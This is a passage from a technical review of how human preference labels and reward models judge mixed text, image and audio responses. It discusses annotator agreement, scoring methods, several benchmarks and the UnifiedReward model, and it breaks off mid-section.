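Suppose that the figures do compare annotators with one another, and that one response in each pair is truly better. Suppose also that every annotator picks the worse response with the same probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

For mixed responses, agreement is 0.627, so e is about 0.25 and each annotator is right about 75% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are:

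(1 − e)³ + 3(1 − e)²e ≈ 0.85

| Route | Agreement | One annotator is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 73.2% | 84% | 93% |
| Text and image to text and image | 62.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Text to audio | 58.7% | 71% | 79% |

The estimates are lower if the percentages measure how often annotators agree with the dataset's labels. If those labels were always right, a single annotator of mixed responses would be right 62.7% of the time, and a majority vote of three annotators would be right 69% of the time.

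The most doubtful assumption is that one response is truly better. If nobody made mistakes, but in every pair 75% of people preferred one recipe and 25% preferred the other, two raters would still agree about 63% of the time. They would agree at the same rate if everyone chose the same recipe in a quarter of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. In that case, a developer would learn nothing from a majority vote on most pairs.

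If all ten annotators judged every pair, the vote counts would help to separate these explanations. Coin tosses would produce some unanimous votes and many near 5–5, while mistakes or differences in taste would produce mostly votes around 7–3 and 8–2. The counts could not distinguish mistakes from taste, but a researcher could test for that by pointing out the prawns to the people who chose that recipe and seeing whether they change their minds.

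Annotators' errors may not be independent either. If an attractive photograph misleads two annotators in the same way, they agree on the wrong answer, and the formula overestimates their accuracy.

A model can match people's choices more often than people match each other's, although some researchers treat agreement between people as the most a model can achieve. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement between experts on long text reports and calls this a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. Under the assumptions above, each expert is right about 83% of the time, so a perfect model would match one expert's choices 83% of the time and the majority choice of three experts 92% of the time. A model can also exceed human agreement when the choices are only a matter of taste. If 75% of people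 prefer one recipe, a model that picks it matches a random person 75% of the time, while two random people match only 62.5% of the time. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, treats human agreement as a conservative reference. It adds that a judge can match the consensus better than a single annotator does without being more reliable than a human.

### Sources of disagreement, and what helps with each

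For text, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two existing datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. More than 75% of the disagreements involved causes such as length, format, technical level or a vague request. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss or consider unimportant, contributed to only 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

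Pictures probably add more errors of perception, because a small fault is easy to overlook. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether more specific questions help. Six annotators, all with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning, judged single generated images in several ways. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

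| What annotators judged | General question | More specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Visual flaws | 0.39, score from 1 to 5 | 0.82, marking the flawed areas |
| Lettering in the image | 0.63, correct or not | 0.89, checking each word |
| Landmarks, styles and named subjects | 0.47, yes or no | 0.64, rating similarity to reference photographs |

When raters had reference photographs, the share of "unsure" answers on landmarks, styles and named subjects fell from 63% to 2.5%, so most of the uncertainty came from not knowing what the subject should look like. Each test used only 30 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement for visual flaws is large. Raters can still mark the same flaw, such as a bent spoon in a recipe photograph, and disagree about whether it spoils the recipe.

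Raters also disagree more when a request includes a negation. In *NegT2IBench*, three annotators checked statements about each image. They were unanimous on 88.3% of statements about what an image should show, but on only 70.2% of those with a negation. A request for a paella without shellfish may produce more rating errors than one for a paella with chicken.

Raters may also see the same faults but weigh them differently. Of the two recipes in the discussion of align-anything-200k, one scores 3 for clear text and 1 for how well its pictures match, and the other scores 2 and 3. If a rater gives the text a weight of w and the pictures 1 − w, the totals are 1 + 2w and 3 − w. The first recipe wins only if w is above two thirds, so one rater can choose it and another reject it without either being wrong.

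*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) compares two methods for rewriting image prompts, and its results show a similar conflict in real data. Annotators found one method's images more attractive for 71% of prompts and less attractive for 15%. They judged that the same method's images matched the request better for 31% of prompts and worse for 36%. A person's overall preference between the methods would depend on how much they cared about looks.

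Asking the two questions separately keeps this information but doesn't determine which matters more. Guidelines can specify how much weight each question gets, which should raise agreement, but the labels then reflect the priorities of whoever wrote the guidelines. A rater's answer to one question may also influence their answer to the other, as the close correlation between visual quality and image-text consistency in InterMT suggests.

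Sometimes neither response is better, and forcing a choice adds a random label. A tie option avoids this, and Omni-Reward, a later reward-model project, includes one. But annotators differ greatly in how often they call ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, one annotator never called a tie and another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, perhaps because they sometimes called a tie when one image was better but the choice was difficult.

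Long responses could also tire people. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), participants judged 20 pairs of text or speech responses and worked faster as they went on, but their ratings did not drift. Speech sessions took 47 minutes on average. In a follow-up with longer trials, where participants also had to listen to the earlier conversation, 10 of 22 people gave nearly the same rating to everything. All 10 had passed an attention check that asked them to tell a sensible answer from nonsense. A second version with a different voice for each speaker took about as long, but only 2 of 23 people did so. Length alone therefore does not explain the uniform ratings, and people rating long illustrated guides may need a separate check that they are still telling good answers from bad.

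### What more raters can fix

Adding raters averages out independent mistakes. Under the earlier assumptions, a majority vote of nine raters would be right about 95% of the time on mixed responses, compared with 85% for three. *HPSv3* (2025), an image-preference project, had 9 to 19 experts score each image and required an agreement of 0.9. More raters don't help when everyone overlooks the same fault. When tastes differ, more raters only show more precisely which taste is more common.

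The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation between annotators from systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict. If some people consistently want shorter recipes, for instance, a majority vote discards information a reward model could use. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning. Training on every individual label lowered this to 58%. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on.

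Some projects remove contested pairs instead. MMRB2's 95% agreement comes partly from this filtering, so it does not measure how often people agree on mixed responses in general.

### Does written feedback make labels more accurate?

In Ji and colleagues' study, language feedback raised agreement between raters on mixed responses from 62.7% to 68.3%. If the raters still judged independently, this rise would mean that each was right about 80% of the time instead of 75%. Having to explain a choice could well make raters more accurate, because people looking for faults in an image are more likely to notice them. But if several raters read the same critique, they may agree more simply because they follow it.

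A modest amount of copying would be enough to raise agreement between two annotators from 62.7% to 68.3%. Suppose each annotator adopts the verdict of a shared critique in 39% of comparisons and otherwise judges as before, and that the critique, like the annotators, is right 75% of the time. Both annotators would follow the critique in about 15% of comparisons, where they would always agree, and they would agree in 62.7% of the rest. Each annotator would still be right only 75% of the time, and a majority vote would be less accurate because annotators would share more errors.

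People follow suggestions this closely in other tasks too. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. When annotators saw no suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels were applied by at least three of five annotators. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, even if they knew the suggestions came from AI. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster.

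The suggestions also raised GPT-4's score, although its answers were the same. Its average F1 score, which falls with both missing and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises agreement, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels are better. Their annotators labelled themes and did not compare responses, so the size of the effect may be different for preference pairs.

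Ji and colleagues do not specify whether people or AI models wrote the feedback for the agreement study, or whether the annotators all saw the same feedback. Feedback raised agreement on text by only 0.9 points, although annotators could have copied it there too. This is slight evidence that copying alone does not explain the gains elsewhere. But annotators may rely less on feedback when they can easily judge the answers themselves.

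An experiment could settle this by randomly giving annotators no critique, a sound critique or a misleading one. If the misleading critique raised agreement as much as the sound one, critiques would mainly be steering people. Asking each annotator to write their own critique before choosing would test whether explaining a choice helps when annotators don't all read the same critique.

### The same answers, read and heard

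Developers who need preferences about speech often convert text conversations to audio and keep the labels collected for the text. Broukhim and colleagues tested this practice with 100 exchanges from PRISM, a collection of real conversations with language models. Each exchange had two possible responses, which some participants read and others heard in a synthetic voice. Participants received the responses one at a time, rated each from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, and then chose a winner or a tie. The analysis included 94 people, with about nine ratings per response in each medium.

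To measure reliability, the researchers used the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from the raters or chance. If one rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). The table applies this formula to their single-rater results:

| Raters per response | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
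| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The study found no statistically significant difference in reliability between speech and text. Both figures are based on ratings of single responses, so they also reflect differences between prompts. A panel can reliably rate the answers to one question above those to another and still be unsure which of two similar answers is better.

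Readers and listeners preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 exchanges, close to what chance would give. Much of this disagreement may be noise rather than an effect of speech. On 30 of the prompts, Broukhim and colleagues randomly split the readers into two halves, and the halves chose the same winner only 54% of the time. For listeners the figure was 56%. The half-panels were smaller and therefore noisier than the full panels, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 53% alone cannot show that speech changes the winner.

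Other results, however, show that hearing the responses rather than reading them strengthened preferences on some prompts and weakened or reversed them on others, by more than chance would explain. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred an answer with three facts, while listeners preferred one with a single fact. In another exchange, one response ended with an invented continuation of the dialogue. Readers largely ignored it, but listeners, who could not skip it, rated that response 41 points below the other. These are two of the largest differences among the 100 prompts, so they are not typical.

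Longer responses received higher ratings in both text and audio, but the effect was about 40% stronger in text, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.045). One possible reason is that listeners cannot see a response's length at a glance or skim it. Participants also rated the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first, whether they read or heard it. Varying the order between people stops this from favouring one response overall, but each person's choice is still biased.

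Listeners also chose a winner on smaller differences in rating, 28 points on average compared with 42 for readers. A developer who turned ratings into labels with a cutoff suited to text would therefore record many real preferences about speech as ties. A more expressive voice seemed to bring listeners closer to readers, so the right cutoff may also depend on the voice.

A text label is weak evidence of what listeners will prefer, especially when the text raters were almost evenly split. Readers and listeners agreed more often when both had strong preferences, so labels for pairs with a wide margin are safer to reuse for speech. For other pairs, a developer needs new ratings from people who hear the responses in varied order, preferably on a numerical scale. Neither set of labels covers responses that combine text and speech, such as a recipe with spoken commentary, because nobody in the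 study judged the two together.

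## Scoring a mixed response as a whole or part by part

The quality of a mixed response depends partly on how its parts relate to one another. Separate scores for the text and the pictures don't measure this, however they are weighted when combined.

Suppose a user asks for an illustrated paella recipe and doesn't mind which kind. A model can write a prawn recipe or a chicken recipe, and add prawn pictures or chicken pictures. Each text and each set of pictures is equally good by itself, but readers prefer the combinations that match:

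| | Prawn pictures | Chicken pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Prawn text | Good | Contradictory |
| Chicken text | Contradictory | Good |

Suppose a rater gives the text a score f without seeing the pictures and the pictures a score g without seeing the text, and the total is f + g. With prawn pictures, the prawn text must give the higher total, so f(prawn) > f(chicken). With chicken pictures, the chicken text must give the higher total, so f(chicken) > f(prawn), which contradicts the first inequality. The same contradiction arises if the total is a weighted sum of the two scores, their product, the lower of the two, or any other function that never falls when a part score rises.

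Redundancy causes a similar problem. If a picture that scores 8 appears twice, the second copy adds 8 to a sum and leaves an average of 8 unchanged. Drift between images affects neither the sum nor the average, because a photograph of a casserole gets the same score whether the picture before it shows the same casserole or a steel pan. An unnecessary image raises a sum if its score is positive, and raises an average if its score is above the average of the other pictures.

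Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Evaluation for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation*, found this pattern in answers from GPT-4o combined with the image generator DALL-E 3. GPT-4o also scored the answers, from 0 to 5. Answers with more steps than the reference answer scored 3.5 for image quality, close to the 3.8 for answers with the right number of steps. But they scored 2.0 instead of 3.0 for helpfulness, and 2.4 instead of 4.0 for the coherence of their images. Many of the extra pictures repeated earlier ones, and GPT-4o had instructions to penalize this. Text quality was also a point lower, so the sum of the text and image quality scores would have reflected some of the problem.

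### When a sum is enough

A rater who scores each part separately can still see the request. If the user asked for a paella without shellfish, the rater can mark down a picture that shows prawns, regardless of the text. Adding up the part scores therefore works well when the request specifies what each part must contain, how many parts there are and their order.

Scoring part by part also works when the candidates differ in only one part. If the recipe text is fixed and only the third picture varies, the match between text and picture depends on the picture alone, so it can count toward the picture's score. Yu and colleagues rely on this in IntReal's next-picture test.

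In most other cases the score needs interaction terms, which depend on two or more parts at once. For a recipe in which step i has text Tᵢ and picture Iᵢ, a simple version is

S = Σ f(Tᵢ) + Σ g(Iᵢ) + Σ m(Tᵢ, Iᵢ) + Σ c(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here m measures how well a picture matches its step, and c measures how consistent two pictures are with each other. A five-step recipe has five m terms and ten c terms. *PaCo-RL* (2025), on training image generators for consistency, supports including c by arguing that preferences about consistency require comparisons between images, which scores for single images cannot replace. Comparing only neighbouring pictures would cut the ten c terms to four, but it could miss a pan that gets slightly deeper at every step. Even comparing every pair cannot show whether a sixth picture is useful or a step is missing, because that depends on the whole sequence.

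An evaluator can also ask questions about how the parts of a response relate to each other. In *IMUG-Bench* (2026), each image has its own checklist, but the judge also sees images from earlier turns when an item asks whether something stayed the same. Wang and colleagues score the image sequence separately from single images, text, and text with images. The sequence score covers whether objects, characters, scenes and artistic style stay consistent.

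### Separate questions, then an overall choice

Human raters can answer questions about the parts and then choose between the complete responses. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, used this procedure to build MMRB2, a benchmark that tests judges against human preferences. Three annotators assessed each pair without knowing which models had produced it. For interleaved responses, they rated each response from 0 to 3 on these questions:

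| Question | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to the text instruction | Whether the response does what the prompt asks or implies |
| Fidelity to the input image | Whether it uses the relevant elements of a picture the user supplied |
| Image quality | Visual appeal and technical errors, such as impossible geometry or wrong anatomy |
| Consistency across images | Whether recurring elements, style and context stay the same where they should |
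| Text-image match | Whether the text contradicts the pictures or adds details they don't support |
| Text quality | Invented content, omissions, faulty logic and unsuitable tone |
| Lettering | Spelling and legibility, if a picture contains words |

The annotators explained their view of each response's quality, then chose between the two responses and explained that choice. They could call either one significantly, marginally or negligibly better, and the two "negligibly" options counted as ties. Hu and colleagues call this a seven-point scale, but the form lists six options, and their rule for turning ratings into preferences treats the two responses equally only if there are six.

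Two of the questions are interaction terms in the sense above. Text-image match covers contradictions, and consistency across images covers drift. None of the questions covers whether a picture was needed. Redundancy is addressed only indirectly, through the consistency guidelines, which allow "appropriate variation when required". In one published example, annotators rejected a response in which a cat barely changed from picture to picture and preferred one in which the cats looked more natural and still matched.

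The overall choice can reflect faults that the form omits, and annotators can weigh the questions differently for each prompt, so a single serious fault can outweigh higher ratings elsewhere. MMRB2 uses only this overall choice as its label.

### Structured checking

Another design breaks the request into requirements and checks them one by one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) took this approach with ISG-Bench, introduced in *Interleaved Scene Graphs for Text-and-Image Generation Evaluation*. It has 1,150 requests across 21 kinds of task, and each request has a reference answer that people wrote or checked. The requests also specify how the response should be structured, for example as four images with a brief description after each.

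The method treats a response as a series of blocks, where a block is an unbroken stretch of text or an image. A language model turns the request into a graph, with blocks as nodes and required relations as links. The evaluation then works at four levels:

1. At the structural level, a program compares the order and number of blocks with what the request called for.
2. At the block level, a multimodal model scores relations such as "text 1 describes image 1" from 1 to 10.
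3. At the image level, it answers yes-or-no questions about objects, their attributes and their positions, such as whether a cat is to the right of a dog.
4. At the holistic level, it reads the whole response beside the reference answer and gives an overall score.

Chen and colleagues checked each level against human annotations. The structural check was always right. Block scores correlated with human scores at 0.72, but at only 0.45 when the model had to answer yes or no. At the image level, 91% of the answers were correct. The holistic judge agreed with people 73% of the time with the reference answer and 54% without it.

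The system can also miss a fault because none of its generated questions covers it. At the image level, these questions matched human-written ones about 81% of the time, but only 55% of the time in tasks that showed a scene or object from several angles.

Results for the same two systems differed greatly from level to level. One system combined the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The other, ISG-Agent, planned its answer, called several image tools and revised the result.

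| Level | Claude with Stable Diffusion 3 | ISG-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (share correct) | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Blocks (1 to 10) | 2.96 | 5.52 |
| Images (share of checks passed) | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Whole response (1 to 10) | 6.25 | 6.26 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the holistic judge cannot assess detailed requirements such as the number of images, even when given the request and a correct answer. That is probably true, but the first three rows also exaggerate the gap. In style transfer, gradual transformations and visual storytelling, the Claude system never produced the required structure. In all three, its block score was exactly 1, the minimum, and its image score was exactly 0. Apparently a response with the wrong structure automatically fails the later checks, so a response with five good pictures instead of the four requested could fail on structure, block score and image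 score.

The results for how-to guides and scientific explanations suggest that the holistic judge was sometimes more reliable than the detailed checks. It gave the Claude system 7.9 and ISG-Agent 6.9, although ISG-Agent had the right structure far more often (80% against 31%). The judge agreed with people 95% of the time on these tasks, though the sample was small. A structural error such as an extra picture may not bother someone learning to fry rice. The detailed checks deserve more trust in tasks such as separating a picture into its objects, where the judge agreed with people only 60% of the time.

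*UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, has separate criteria for each of its 1,000 questions, all of which need both text and images in the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the criteria from a reference answer, and people removed duplicates, added missing points and kept only items that all reviewers accepted. This left 10,417 criteria, about half for images and half for text. A response's score is the share of criteria it meets.

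Some of the criteria in this sum compare parts of the response. One requires each image to show the action in the matching numbered step, and another requires each drawing to build on the one before. A summed score can therefore reflect contradiction and drift, provided that some criteria cover more than one part. However, UEval has about ten criteria per question and weights them equally, so a response that fails only the match between steps and pictures still scores around 90.

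UEval also accepts answers whose text and image were generated separately. Four open models, including BAGEL, could not produce both in one pass, so Li and colleagues gave them each question twice, once for the text and once for the image. As a result, the text could not refer to what the image actually showed.

People and the judge agreed on about 90% of criteria in a sample of answers from GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model. This suggests that the judge usually marks individual criteria correctly, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the response that meets more criteria. Scores for the same answers also varied with the judge, mainly in tasks that needed several pictures. Across six judges, scores ranged from 56 to 79 for drawing guides and from 80 to 86 for questions about landmarks, which need only one picture.

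### A formula with synergy

For the benchmark eval-anything, Ji and colleagues combine part scores and interactions in a formula. It covers text (T), visual content (V) and audio (A), and adds up one term for each pair of media in the answer. The term for text and visual content is

½ × α × (S_T + S_V) × S_TV

S_T and S_V measure how well each medium follows the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 10. S_TV measures synergy, which is how relevant the two media are to each other, how consistent they are, and how much one enriches the other. α measures modality selection. Ji and colleagues asked 25 people which combination of media they would expect for a request, and α is the share who chose the combination the model produced.

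Suppose 15 of the 25 people want text with an image, so α is 0.6:

| Text score | Image score | Sum | Synergy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 | ½ × 0.6 × 18 × 0.5 = 2.70 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 0.9 | ½ × 0.6 × 14 × 0.9 = 3.78 |

The response with better parts scores higher when the part scores are added, but lower under the formula. It would need a synergy above 0.7 to score higher under the formula too.

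Modality selection sharply lowers the score of a response that includes an unwanted medium. When a model produces all three media, each of the three pairs is weighted by a third of the share of people who wanted all three. Suppose 60% of people want text with an image and 10% want audio too, every part scores 8, and every synergy is 0.6. Text with an image then scores 2.88, and adding audio lowers the score to 0.48. If everyone had wanted all three, the score would be 4.8, the same as for a two-part response that everyone wanted. Dividing by three thus keeps a model from scoring higher simply because three media form more pairs.

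The formula misses several cases. A response in a single medium forms no pairs, so it scores zero even if most people wanted only text. Modality selection covers which kinds of media appear but not the number of pictures, and no term compares one picture with another. The formula can therefore penalize an unwanted soundtrack, but not an unnecessary fifth photograph or a pan that changes shape between pictures, unless the visual score happens to reflect them.

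Multiplication also makes synergy very powerful. If synergy is zero, a perfect recipe with irrelevant pictures scores zero, below a poor recipe with matching pictures. A cook who can ignore the pictures would probably disagree. In *UniWeaver*, Chen and colleagues went to the other extreme with fixed weights:

0.45 × text coverage + 0.10 × writing quality + 0.35 × visual coverage + 0.10 × image-text alignment

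Each criterion is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Poor image-text alignment alone can lower the total score by at most 0.10, so a response with no alignment can still reach 0.90. That is higher than the 0.825 for a response with perfect alignment but only 0.5 for visual coverage. In practice, a response whose pictures contradict the text would often lose marks for coverage too.

The results for eval-anything depend heavily on a trained synergy judge, which agreed with human annotators 66.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, since people also often disagree with each other about mixed responses. Even so, an error in the synergy score matters more here than in most formulas because that score multiplies everything else. In the worked example, mixing up the two synergy scores would make the wrong response win by a wide margin.

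Scores for synergy between images and audio hardly varied across seven models, from 0.65 to 0.70, while scores for synergy between text and images ranged from 0.29 to 0.55. The judge may not detect differences in how well images and audio fit together. But all seven models called the same image and audio generators, so the fit may have differed little between them.

These weaknesses affect the rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in every medium, including 9.5 against 7.7 for text. Llama had better synergy between its text and the other media, and slightly better modality selection, so its final score was 3.08 and Gemini's was 3.05. The judge is too unreliable for a difference of 0.03 to show which model is better.

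Applying the formula to each model's average scores reproduces the published totals, so Ji and colleagues combined averages from separate tests and did not calculate the formula response by response. A model may have produced its best parts on one set of prompts and its best synergy on another. Using the formula as a reward in training would require all the scores for the same response.

### The case for each approach

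Scoring each part separately helps developers find what to fix. On UEval, GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Instant had similar overall scores (66.4 and 65.2), but GPT-5-Thinking was better at text (83.8 to 77.7) and worse at images (49.1 to 52.8). An overall preference would hide this difference, although written reasons can provide some of the same information. The MMRB2 annotators had to give reasons for their overall choice.

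Scoring part by part can also take less work, but only sometimes. A developer can reuse existing text raters and image reward models, and specific questions can raise agreement among annotators, so fewer people may need to judge each item. But the MMRB2 form requires at least 12 ratings and two explanations before the annotator makes the choice that becomes the label. With checklists, most of the human effort goes into writing and reviewing the criteria at the start, and applying them to each new model takes little work. Li and colleagues contrast checklists with comparisons between whole responses, which require many pairs for an accurate ranking and can give different scores when the set of models changes.

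Scoring each part separately during training gives more information about what the model should change. If a recipe loses a comparison because of a bad photograph, a single overall label also makes its good instructions less likely. But training that raises part scores separately will not make the parts fit together, and it may lead the model to add attractive but unnecessary pictures.

A shared interaction term can reduce this problem. *Discrete Preference Learning for Personalized Multimodal Generation* (2026) describes a system that produces a text and an image suited to a user's tastes. The image's reward is its similarity to images associated with that user, plus γ times its similarity to the generated text. The text gets the equivalent reward, with the same text-image term, so both rewards rise when the text and image match. A mismatch still lowers both rewards regardless of which part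 is wrong, so correct instructions lose reward when the photograph shows the wrong ingredient.

Automatic judges' scores also match human ratings less closely for relations between parts than for text. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72 for text quality, but only 0.43 for coherence between images and 0.40 for coherence between text and images. Adding an interaction term therefore lets the score cover these relations but can make it noisier. Newer judges may have narrowed the gap between text and relations.

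The main argument for judging a response as a whole is that users receive it as a whole, and only a judgment of the complete response can cover everything that matters to them. In *OpenING*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) also argue that choosing between two responses gives more stable results than scoring them. Their raters considered seven criteria, including image-text coherence, consistency across steps and completeness, but picked a single overall winner. When two responses seemed equal, raters had to say which one they leaned towards.

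Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's text could be more informative than text from human annotators, but that natural photographs were still preferable to generated images. Anyone comparing whole answers has to weigh the text against the images. The human answers won 83% of their comparisons, and GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 won 78%, but these percentages don't show how much the photographs affected the results. InterMT's labels for single turns can also conflict with its labels for whole conversations.

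A score for the whole response is also less reliable when the judge overlooks details. The holistic judge in ISG-Bench saw the entire response but missed requirements that a program could count. Asking about the parts first, as the MMRB2 form does, may help raters notice such faults, although one answer can influence the next.

### How well part scores predict the overall choice

If part scores predicted people's choices accurately, a developer could collect only the part scores and calculate the rest. The weights can come from data. In *VisionReward* (2024), a model answers a series of yes-or-no questions about an image or video, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce human preferences:

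P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( Σ wₖ [xₖ(A) − xₖ(B)] )

Here xₖ is 1 if the answer to question k is yes and 0 if it is no, and wₖ is the weight of that question. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted checklist as the reward. *VisionReward* applies it to single images and videos, but for a mixed response the checklist could include questions about contradictions, repetition and unnecessary pictures. Each question would still have the same weight for every prompt, even though a prawn in the picture is a minor slip for one user and decisive for another.

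For interleaved responses, Liu and colleagues measured how closely several automatic scores followed human ratings of helpfulness. They used rank correlation, which compares how two measures order the responses:

| Automatic score | What it measures | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Similarity of the text to a reference text | 0.37 |
| Text-image CLIPScore | Similarity of the text and the images | 0.09 |
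| DreamSim | Visual similarity of the images to reference images | 0.06 |
| Image-image CLIPScore | Similarity of the images to reference images | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | Helpfulness of the whole response | 0.57 |

Only the text score predicted helpfulness at all well, and a judgment of the whole response did better. But the low figures for images don't show that people ignored the pictures, because text-image CLIPScore was a poor measure of how well the text and images matched. Its correlation with people's own ratings of text-image coherence was only 0.2. The responses also came from four systems, two of which were much worse than the others at both text and images. BERTScore may have done well partly because it separated the weak systems from the strong ones, which is easier than choosing between two good recipes.

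A better test would use only human ratings, so that poor automatic measures could not distort the result. The MMRB2 form provides suitable data because the same person rates the parts of two responses and makes an overall choice between them. A researcher could fit the regression once with only the ratings for text and image quality, and again with text-image match and consistency added. The improvement in predicting choices on pairs not used to fit the regression would show how much the interactions contribute to people's choices.

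The most informative pairs would be those where a sum of part scores and an overall score favour different responses. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) used a similar method for single images, choosing 194 pairs on which a reward model trained on overall feedback clearly disagreed with one trained on specific features, such as how bright or funny an image is. Three people then judged each pair for overall preference and, in separate tasks, for each of eight features. For mixed responses, the same procedure would pair recipes that have well-made but mismatched text and pictures with plainer ones whose text and pictures match.

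## Reward models that cover both understanding and generation

Developers call several reward models unified because each one scores both text answers about images or videos (understanding) and generated images or videos (generation). Each response is still only text, only an image or only a video, so a model may do both jobs well without ever having processed a response that combines text and an image.

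Earlier reward models mostly handled one task each. PickScore scored generated images, LLaVA-Critic scored answers about images, and VisionReward used separate models for images and videos.

### UnifiedReward

In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) merged existing datasets into about 236,000 examples and trained one reward model, UnifiedReward, on all of them. They released it in March 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026.

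| What the model judges | Pairs | Responses scored singly | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 36,000 | 32,700 | EvalMuse, HPD, Open-Image-Preferences |
| Text answers about images | 25,000 | 25,000 | LLaVA-Critic |
| Generated videos | 10,000 | 56,600 | VideoDPO, LiFT-HRA, VideoFeedback |
| Text answers about videos | 17,000 | 34,000 | ShareGPTVideo |

The paper calls this a human preference dataset, but some of the labels are automatic. A scoring program ranked the VideoDPO pairs, and a language model scored the ShareGPTVideo answers. Some of the human pairs are also easier than the choices a reward model has to make in training. In EvalMuse, at least three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues paired only the highest- and lowest-rated images for each prompt.

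UnifiedReward starts from LLaVA-OneVision 7B, an open model that takes in images and video and writes text. It is a generative reward model that writes a score when given one response and a sentence such as "image 1 is better than image 2" when given two. All the pairs use this wording, but the scores keep the scale of their source dataset, so the prompt has to state the criteria. A direct verdict takes about one second, or about three with a short reason.

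### Does learning one task help with another?

Wang and colleagues expected the tasks to reinforce each other, since a model that understands images better should also notice more faults in generated ones. They compared UnifiedReward with reward models trained on a single task. The figures show accuracy on four benchmarks, where guessing scores about 50%.

| Training data | Answers about images | Answers about videos | Generated images | Generated videos |
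|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| The same task only | 47.4 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| The same task only, with more training steps | 49.0 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| All four tasks | 66.1 | 84.0 | 70.9 | 79.3 |

The benchmarks are VL-RewardBench, ShareGPTVideo, GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-RewardBench. The paper labels the last column GenAI-Bench, but three of that column's four figures match the VideoGen-RewardBench results elsewhere in the paper.

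In the third row, each single-task model was trained for as many steps as UnifiedReward. Wang and colleagues conclude that UnifiedReward's advantage does not come merely from more data, but the extra steps only repeat the same examples, so this test cannot rule that explanation out. Their better evidence is a model trained on 10,000 examples from each of four tasks. It was right on 58.1% of answers about images, compared with 47.4% for the model trained on 50,000 examples of that task alone. For answers about videos and generated images, it came within two points of the single-task models, again with a fraction of their relevant examples.

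Some of this transfer may have little to do with understanding pictures. Training only on generated images raised accuracy on answers about images from 29.6% to 41.0%, which is still worse than guessing between two options. A base model that scores this far below chance makes systematic errors, such as favouring one position or failing to give a usable verdict, and practice on any comparison task could correct them. Transfer in the other direction was more convincing, as training only on answers about images raised accuracy on generated images from 53.2% to 61.8%, close to the 64.0% reached by training on generated images themselves.

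The balance of tasks in the training data also affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues kept 10,000 examples of generated videos and tripled the data for the other three tasks, accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%. It rose to 72.9% when they tripled the video data too. A developer who added a few thousand comparisons of illustrated recipes to such a mixture would probably need to sample them more often than their share of the data.

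### Turning verdicts into training pairs

UnifiedReward was first used to produce preference pairs for DPO. For each prompt, the model being trained generates ten outputs. UnifiedReward compares them in five pairs, which gives five winners and five losers, and then scores all ten individually. The preference pair consists of the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the image generator SDXL, using PickScore to rate the results. The rating rose from 57.8 to 60.9 with scores alone, to 62.9 with comparisons alone, and to 68.3 with both. If the scores and comparisons always agreed, adding the comparisons would make no difference, because the top-scoring output would always win and the bottom-scoring one would always lose. The two must therefore often disagree, or many outputs must receive the same score.

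The next table compares DPO on these pairs with DPO on pairs from another source.

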